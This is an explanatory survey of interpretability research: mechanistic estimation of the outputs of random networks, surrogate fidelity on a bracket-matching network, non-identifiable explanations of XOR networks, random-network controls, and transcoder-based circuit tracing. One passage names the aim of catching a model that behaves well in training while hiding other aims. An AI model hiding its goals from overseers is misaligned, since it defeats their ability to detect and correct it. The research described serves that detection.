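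A single neuron shows why calculating a network's average output from its structure might be more accurate than estimating it from samples. Suppose the neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, leaves positive ones unchanged, and receives random inputs from a standard normal distribution. Calculus shows that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 100 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.06.

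In later layers, the activations no longer follow an exact bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, summarize the distribution of the activations and update this summary layer by layer until they reach the output. The summary contains averages, measures of how activations vary together, and corrections for how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Including more corrections makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but requires more computation.

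The researchers tested the method on simple networks with random weights and 256 neurons in each layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best methods had an average squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers a restricted class of activation functions that doesn't include the one in the main experiments, though the researchers expect it to extend. In practice the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code.

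The structural method's advantage is greatest for rare events. In one test, researchers estimated how often a network's output would cross a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. If none of those samples crosses the threshold, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. With the same computation, the structural method could estimate probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. A developer worried about a rare disaster would find that much more useful than a test that found no failures.

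Unlike the compact proofs, these estimates can be wrong without warning. The researchers knew how accurate the estimates were because they had also run each network on about 17 billion random inputs. The theorem helps, but it concerns the average error over networks with random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular network.

ARC has since extended its methods to other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimates that are competitive with sampling for several of them, including the share of possible solutions that satisfy a random logic puzzle. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

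The larger aim is to estimate how often a real model would cause a catastrophe, and to keep training it until the estimate is acceptably low. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the 2026 paper, suggests that good estimates for the most advanced models could reveal a model that behaves well throughout training while hiding other aims. For now, the methods work only on untrained networks. Training creates specific patterns in the weights, and corrections that are negligible in a random network can then become important. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps for this reason.

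ARC proposes updating a set of hints at each step of training to indicate which patterns the estimator should track. It has not yet shown that this works. The hints would have to identify the structure that training produces in a large model, as Nanda and colleagues did by hand for a network trained on modular addition.

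## A bracket-matching network whose simplified versions fail on new inputs

Researchers can run a tiny arithmetic network on every possible input, but for most networks they have to compare the original with its simplified version on a sample and hope the two agree on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested for this agreement in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained a small transformer to match brackets, simplified one part of it in three ways, and compared each version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar strings.

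### Brackets and depth

In a balanced string, each opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and pairs never cross. So ( { } ) is balanced, but ( { ) } is not. The depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The table shows the depth at each position in an unfinished string.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
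| Bracket | ( | { | { | } | } |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only the round bracket at position 1 is still open, so if the next bracket closes a pair, it must be round. A program can find that bracket by going back to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is 1.

Friedman and colleagues trained the transformer to predict each next bracket in 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. The transformer had two layers, each with one attention head (a single attention operation with its own weights). Its method seemed to resemble the one above. The first layer spread its attention across the whole string and computed the depth. The second put most of its attention on the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

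The researchers then measured how well the network predicted closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. It was always right on patterns from the training data with the bracket types changed, so that ( { } ) might become { ( ) }. It was almost always right on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training, up to a depth of 20.

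### Three simplified versions of one attention head

All three simplifications applied to the second layer's attention. For each position, this layer computes two lists of 32 numbers, called a query and a key. It multiplies the current position's query by the key of each position so far, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives a score sⱼ for each position j, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention:

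share of position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

One simplification was dimensionality reduction. The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which they varied most, and kept only the first few, for example reducing 32 numbers to four. Another was clustering, which grouped similar queries and similar keys and replaced each one with the centre of its group. Both methods produce results that a person can inspect. In a plot of the main directions or a chart of the clusters, positions with the same depth mostly appear together.

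The last simplification left the queries and keys unchanged but gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. Unlike dimensionality reduction and clustering, it doesn't depend on a sample of data.

In each case, the researchers put the simplified values back into the network, left everything else unchanged, and ran the modified network on whole strings. They measured how far its attention differed from the original's and how often the two networks predicted the same bracket. These surrogates share most of their steps with the original, so they should match it more easily than a regression fitted to COMPAS scores, without access to the model's internals, would match COMPAS.

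### Too pessimistic and too optimistic

The simplified network, which kept only four directions, made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the two agreed considerably less often. Simplifying the network by clustering gave a similar result. Anyone using either simplified version to predict the original's behaviour would have expected mistakes that it didn't make.

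The single-choice version stayed close to the original on both familiar and new patterns but diverged from it on more deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate and so would have made the original look more capable than it was. Friedman and colleagues found that the original sometimes gave the right bracket the largest share of attention but also gave too much to the others.

For example, suppose the right bracket scores 5 and each of 20 other positions scores 0. The right bracket then gets 148 / (148 + 20), or 88% of the attention. With 200 other positions, it gets only 43%, although it still has the highest score. The single-choice version gives it 100% in both cases. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that softmax attention spreads out in this way as inputs grow. This may be part of the reason here, since deeper nesting requires longer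 strings.

The result for new patterns needs some qualification, because the familiar patterns were unusually easy. Ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 patterns, and each extra pair more than triples the number, so two long strings almost never share one. This is why the test strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 symbols. The researchers also drew a fresh sample from the same source as the training data. Nearly all of its strings had new patterns, and the simplified networks did about as badly on it as on long strings with new patterns. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have revealed much of this problem. The deeper strings are a clearer case of distribution shift, because the training data contained no similar strings.

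### What the main directions leave out

Some of the strongest directions recorded whether the depth was odd or even. This helps because the bracket the network needs always has the same depth as the current position, but it isn't enough. In the string in the table, the current depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is the curly one at position 3. A network that relied only on whether the depth was odd or even would close that bracket a second time. The four-direction version kept more information than this but made similar mistakes. On new patterns, its attention usually went too far back, by an even number of positions.

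With eight directions, the simplified network explained some of the original's mistakes at familiar depths, where both networks tended to confuse depths that differed by two, but it failed to predict the original's successes at depths 11 and 12.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. One is the choice of data used for the simplification. Suppose that the keys for depths 1 to 10 lie at the points (1, 0), (2, 0), ..., (10, 0), and that the keys for depths 11 and 12 lie at (10, 1) and (10, 2). In a sample with no depth above 10, only the first number varies, so dimensionality reduction drops the second. The keys for depths 10, 11 and 12 then all become (10, 0), and the simplified network can't distinguish them. Including deeper strings in the sample would prevent this.

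The other cause is that a network may represent an important feature only weakly, which better data would not fix. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify its inputs by an easy feature and by a hard one, and did both perfectly on held-out data. Just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear groups for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. The gap arose partly because the network had learned the easy feature first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Methods that learn to reconstruct a network's activations probably have a similar bias, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns, because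 getting a weak feature wrong adds less to their error.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a more extreme example in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After one of its early layers, two of 768 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95% of it, but the model then predicted text about as well as if choosing at random among 3,441 words or word fragments. This simplified model is clearly unfaithful to the original. The four-direction bracket network is more dangerous because it passes an easy test and could be mistaken for a faithful one.

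### Predicting computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers that predict the next character in computer code. Each transformer had four layers, with four attention heads per layer. The researchers trained them on about 200,000 Java functions and tested them on other Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

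Agreement was consistently lower for the unfamiliar languages. The gap was small for spaces and standard keywords, which a network can often predict from the last few characters, and larger for closing brackets and words that had appeared earlier in the function. One head had the largest effect. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 directions, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. This head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, which requires it to pick out one exact place. But 75% agreement on familiar code is already poor, so a careful researcher would have rejected the surrogate before trying another language.

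Distribution shift doesn't always reduce fidelity. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code offers other clues to the right bracket. In a test of simple written commands, the simplified networks matched the original as well on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar ones, but slightly less well on longer sequences. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether handling the new inputs requires something that the simplification dropped.

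All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying many together might cause larger failures. The original network's skill at matching brackets is easy to reproduce. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained similar two-layer networks on the same bracket language, and those networks correctly closed 98.2% to 100% of widely separated pairs in held-out strings.

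### Fitting and testing on harder inputs

The obvious remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs when fitting the surrogate. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, which converts small transformers into short programs. They trained the transformers on inputs of up to about 50 symbols, then fitted and tested the programs on inputs of up to 150. They accepted a program only if it matched the transformer's whole output on at least 90% of inputs. They extracted a four-line program for brackets of one type nested up to four deep. It counts the opening and closing brackets, allows a closing bracket only if one is open, and allows the string to end only if the counts are equal.

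The researchers could usually extract a program when the transformer worked on longer inputs. Six transformers were nearly perfect at familiar lengths but failed at greater ones. When the researchers fitted programs to these six using only familiar lengths, the method began to work for three, but the resulting programs stopped matching the transformers on longer inputs and so could not be used to explain the failures a user would most want to understand.

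Other recent studies find a similar weakness in circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers isolate to explain one behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that a circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water. Its method for finding more stable circuits improved accuracy on shifted inputs by up to 56%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that even variants of one task can need different circuits, so its method groups examples by how the model seems to process them, then looks for a circuit in each group.

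Testers should also look separately at cases that the original model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) examined circuits for a task in which GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. An overall agreement rate can hide this difference. If a model is right 95% of the time, a circuit that matches 99% of its correct answers and 25% of its errors still agrees with it on about 95% of prompts.

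### Predicting failures in advance

Ideally, studying a network on familiar inputs would show what it will do on new ones, including where it will fail. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting such failures a significant challenge for current methods.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of round brackets were balanced. In the training data, every unbalanced string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. The two rules give different answers for the string ) (, which has equal counts but incorrect nesting. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but they followed different rules on new kinds of strings. A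 few judged the new strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on half of the unbalanced strings in training.

Some networks had attention heads that marked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. A network that showed such a head on familiar strings was likely to check the nesting on new ones. But the heads didn't always help it do so. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of marking head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while networks with another type got better.

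The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Intervention results, too, may hold only for the kind of input they were tested on.

Knowledge of a mechanism can still help predict individual errors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. They located activations that carried a key intermediate result, such as which of two names was the right answer. They copied these activations from the run on each new prompt into runs on prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the answers to those prompts didn't change as expected, the researchers predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was wrong.

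This method did best in eight of ten tests with altered prompts. When the researchers changed the language of the names in the sentence-completion task, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. The AUCs were 0.81 and 0.77 on multiple-choice questions with distracting text added, a task whose mechanism researchers understand much less well.

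## One small network with many explanations

Friedman and colleagues compared three simplified versions of a bracket network with the original, but nobody could list every simplified version that would have matched it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for a computer to go through all the explanations of a given form. They found that the explanations were usually not identifiable, meaning that the evidence did not single out one of them.

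### Every circuit and every reading

Their main example was a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. To find circuits, the researchers deleted part of the network and accepted the rest as a circuit if it still got every test example right on its own. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation gives every neuron a logic gate and a cut-off, so that activations above the cut-off count as 1 and those below as 0. It passes if each neuron's 0 or 1 always matches its gate's output on the test data.

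In this one network, 85 circuits passed. They had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network, two of which are easy to work through by hand. These two use the gates NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. In the first interpretation, neuron 1 computes NAND with a cut-off of −0.003, and neuron 2 computes NOR with a cut-off of 0.693. In the second, neuron 1 computes NOR with a cut-off of 0.321, and neuron 2 computes NAND with a cut-off of 0.230. Both can be valid because each neuron has three activation levels, and moving the cut-off changes which side the middle level falls on.

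| Inputs | Activation of both neurons | First reading (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Second reading (neuron 1, neuron 2) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | High | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | Low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In both readings, the network outputs 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. The readings differ only in which neuron computes NAND and which computes NOR. The simplest description of these neurons is that their activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. A reading with three values per neuron could have captured this, but the search allowed only two.

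The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. Some of the 24 interpretations have identical cut-offs and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. Still, the number of interpretations grew quickly with network size. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, even though the researchers examined only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

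### Swapping values between runs

The two readings agree on every input, but they imply different results if someone changes a neuron. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 1, so both neurons are low. An experimenter overwrites neuron 1 with the middle value it has when the inputs are 0 and 1. In the first reading, NAND changes from 0 to 1 and the answer becomes 1. In the second, the middle value still counts as 0, so the answer stays 0. The network can give only one of these answers, so at least one reading must be wrong.

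This is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records an internal value. They then run it on another input, the base, with the recorded value in place of the usual one. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm that is supposed to explain the network, and check whether the two outputs match. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which they do:

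IIA = (1/N²) Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The sum runs over every choice of base and source among N inputs. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to check.

The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The definition requires a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states. Changing something in the network and then translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In one example, an algorithm checks whether the first two of four inputs are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and then compares the two answers. A pair of neurons in the network holds the answer to the first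 check, and the translation gets that answer by testing whether the two neurons have the same value.

Méloux and colleagues applied the interchange test to the second XOR network. They tried 56 formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. Four formulas passed with a perfect IIA, in 12 placements altogether. All four are versions of the same method, "at least one input is 1, but not both", with some steps negated or repeated. All 12 placements put the "both" step in neuron 2, which favours the second reading over the first. But the "at least one" step could go in either neuron 1 or a third neuron that the circuit had left out.

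For this network, the swaps left little doubt about which method it used, but some doubt about where in the network the method was carried out. They were less decisive elsewhere. In the first XOR network, the researchers tested only two algorithms, and both passed, with 159 placements between them. When they varied the size of the network, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid placement. More generally, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention does not necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

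### Matching a network to any algorithm

A large network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore often use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to turn a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap part of that list and then convert the list back into activations. Usually they train the map until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's.

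Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test shows almost nothing if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task by some map. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

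Roughly, the proof works because the activations then uniquely identify the input. A complicated enough map can use them to look up the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate value, and store it in the part of the list that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the map can convert the list into whatever activations produce the algorithm's answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

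The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family on completing sentences with the right name, the same task as in the GPT-2 circuits that Zhang examined. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible map, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also match it to the smaller trained models, although only the two larger ones could do the task.

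However, a map trained on sentences with one set of names matched poorly on sentences with another set. A perfect map can also be hard to find even when the theorem guarantees that one exists. In a task like the four-input example, one candidate algorithm began by copying the first input, and its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think even their most flexible map was not flexible enough.

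Geiger and colleagues recount that philosophers met a similar problem decades ago. According to an early theory, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states. Critics replied that such mappings are so easy to find that almost anything would count as computing almost anything, and many philosophers concluded that the theory needed stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues think the best place to look for these conditions is in how well an explanation generalizes and predicts. The result with new names supports their view, since it separated memorized matches from ones that might be real.

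### A salmon in a scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons at once. If someone tests 1,000 places where nothing is happening and accepts any result that has at most a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 50 places will seem to respond.

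*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. Several popular methods, including heat maps, probes, circuits and causal abstraction, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper argues that researchers should treat and report an explanation as a statistical estimate, which can be uncertain or wrong.

It describes an explanation as a surrogate that someone chooses to answer questions about a network. Three choices define the task:

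- the questions the surrogate should answer, and how much each one counts, such as what the network outputs on ordinary inputs or what it outputs after a swap
- the forms the surrogate may take, such as circuits or weighted sums of activations
- the measure of error when the surrogate gives a wrong answer

The best surrogate is the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

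Here e is a candidate explanation and D is the measure of error. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, L is 1 − IIA. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

The paper then separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

1. Estimation error. The result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the researcher has made many comparisons without correcting for them.
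2. Misspecification. Even the best surrogate of the allowed form fits badly. A search for a short formula will fail in this way if the network's outputs follow no short formula.
3. Non-identifiability. Several incompatible surrogates fit equally well, as with the XOR network.
4. A mismatch between measurement and claim. A researcher shows that a probe can read a value from a network and concludes that the network uses it.

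More data reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability. More test examples would not help choose between the two readings of the XOR network, because both readings predict the same output for every input.

### Comparing a finding with random networks

The paper's remedy for dead salmons is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If the method scores as well on many of them as it does on the trained network, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned. With B random networks, the formula is:

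p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If seven of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even 20 random networks can be enough to get below the threshold, because p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The paper tests this on BERT, an early transformer, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the words of a sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive or negative. They then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The trained network's probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the random networks' probes at any layer. Their advantage over the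 random networks did grow in the later layers. Without this comparison, a researcher might have concluded that BERT computes sentiment throughout.

A random network can do well because it still gives each word its own consistent list of numbers. Some trace of the words in a sentence therefore survives the random layers, and a probe can learn that the trace of "awful" usually goes with a bad review. The result shows that these probes were weak evidence that BERT had learned to compute sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

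The same test can also support a finding. Probes identified parts of speech significantly better from BERT's middle layers than from random networks. The researchers also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. The model's initial representations of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. By the last layers, the difference was far too large to be due to chance, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in its representations of single words.

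*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of check to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. The dictionary is usually too large for people to read, so researchers have a language model write a description of each feature. They then measure how well another run of the language model can tell from the description where in a text the feature is active.

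Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In many cases, especially with larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, so the scores apparently reflect regularities in the text that even random layers preserve.

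In the random networks, a feature was usually active on only one word or a few, while in the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Even if "active on the word 'Tuesday'" accurately describes a feature, it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are and routinely including random networks for comparison.

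### Groups of neurons in language models

A random control has to test the specific claim being made. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model instead answered "Simba", a character it needed to identify to reach the answer. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't rule out that another group could have done the same job.

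Yavuz tested this on three smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons and two-step questions like the riddle. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to try them all. Yavuz overwrote neurons instead of removing them, using their values from the first step of the question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 cases, overwriting the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of those, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to do the same. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

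Another experiment shows how an ordinary control can mislead. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important when a small model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. So although the model needed these neurons, there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

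### Ways to narrow the set

The simplest response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activations but not compute anything complicated from them. In the Pythia experiments, a linear map matched the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task. This looks like what a good test should do, although Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify the intuition formally. But the restriction relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. The restriction also doesn't exclude every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can create a causal link between unrelated features, so that changing the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

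Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which removes the repeated steps from the XOR formulas but can't settle every case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are equally simple, and since the network treats A and B exactly alike, no reasonable preference could favour one of them.

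Asking more questions works better here. Suppose X is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network on every question, and it is the least simple of the three. As long as some candidate matches on every question, extra questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, it is hard to know which questions to ask, because a backup route may become active only under certain conditions.

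Some of the remaining disagreement may be harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so there will always be more than one. For example, a program and the circuit diagram of the computer running it don't contradict each other. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail and the behaviour to be explained, and still found explanations that could not all be true.

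### What people can do with one explanation among many

Pragmatists think an explanation only has to be useful for some purpose, such as predicting or controlling a model. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A physicist can use whichever is more convenient. Realists, who think a network really runs one particular algorithm, need evidence that singles it out, so non-identifiability is a much bigger problem for them.

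The pragmatist view seems right for predictions shared by all the surviving explanations. Either reading of the XOR network is enough for someone who only wants to know its output, but not for someone who wants to edit neuron 1, because the readings predict different effects from the edit. Finding another explanation also wouldn't invalidate a proof of a network's accuracy, like those of Gross and colleagues, or the discovery that a network relies on something like the text printed on X-rays.

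Claims that something is absent are much less secure. In the network with two copies of its input, someone who found the circuit with only A might delete A to stop the network from outputting 1, but B would keep it working as before. Rudin and colleagues encountered a similar problem, an instance of the Rashomon effect, when models with and without race fitted the COMPAS scores almost equally well.

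An explanation may also have to satisfy someone who didn't choose the method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers a company that files a circuit with a regulator as evidence of how its model works. The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and concluded that the evidence did not hold up when those choices were reasonably changed. A regulator who received only one circuit could not see this.

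*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. For the two-copy network, that would mean reporting that either neuron is enough. Where nobody can list them all, researchers can at least state their assumptions. *Position* (2026), which audited a sample of interpretability papers, gives the example of a well-known study of GPT-2's circuit for the sentence-completion task. The study did not state whether the circuit included every route the model could take to the answer.

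## Replacement models of a large language model

Méloux and colleagues could list every explanation of a given form because their networks had only a handful of neurons. A large language model has billions of weights, so researchers have to settle for one explanation and test it as well as they can. In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to produce such explanations by replacing part of a language model with a more readable surrogate. They applied the method to a small 18-layer transformer and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

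### Swapping neurons for features

In most layers of a transformer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and processes the information at each position in the text. Its neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

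Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a transcoder, a second network that learns to produce an MLP's output from the same input. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only rebuilds activations, a transcoder imitates a step of the calculation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found their features at least as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders.

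In the 2025 version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here xₖ is the list of the model's activations at layer k, aₖ is the list of feature activations, and ŷₗ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l. E and D are weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between ŷₗ and the true output and a penalty for active features.

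The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each word or word fragment, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

The researchers then ran the small model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs. On 50% of test prompts, this replacement model and the original gave the same most likely next word. The test words were harder to predict than those in ordinary text, because the researchers left out words that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. But they also left out every word that the original got wrong, and Zhang's results for GPT-2 suggest that a surrogate may do much worse on those. Even at its best, this surrogate could not replace the original. Small errors in one layer change the inputs to the next,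 and the transcoder never saw such inputs in training.

### A graph for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer surrogate that works only for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns and a rescaling step at their values from the original run. The surrogate then gives exactly the same output as the original.

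This agreement is not evidence that the surrogate is any good. A useless transcoder would agree just as well, because the error terms would do all the work. The benefit of the construction is that it makes the steps easy to trace. With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The contribution of a source s to a target t is:

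A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. In one example, the prompt contained the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, "(N", which the small model completed with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters, and then to features that promote "DAG".

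A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence. The researchers then sort similar features into groups by hand and draw a simplified diagram. Both steps lose information. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from error terms. For one acronym prompt, the default setting cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55, and the score fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers chose not to score the final hand-drawn diagrams, which leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem.

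### Where the trail ends

An error term has no incoming arrows, so nobody can trace it further back. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through features, and the other 39% started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share from the prompt was only 37%.

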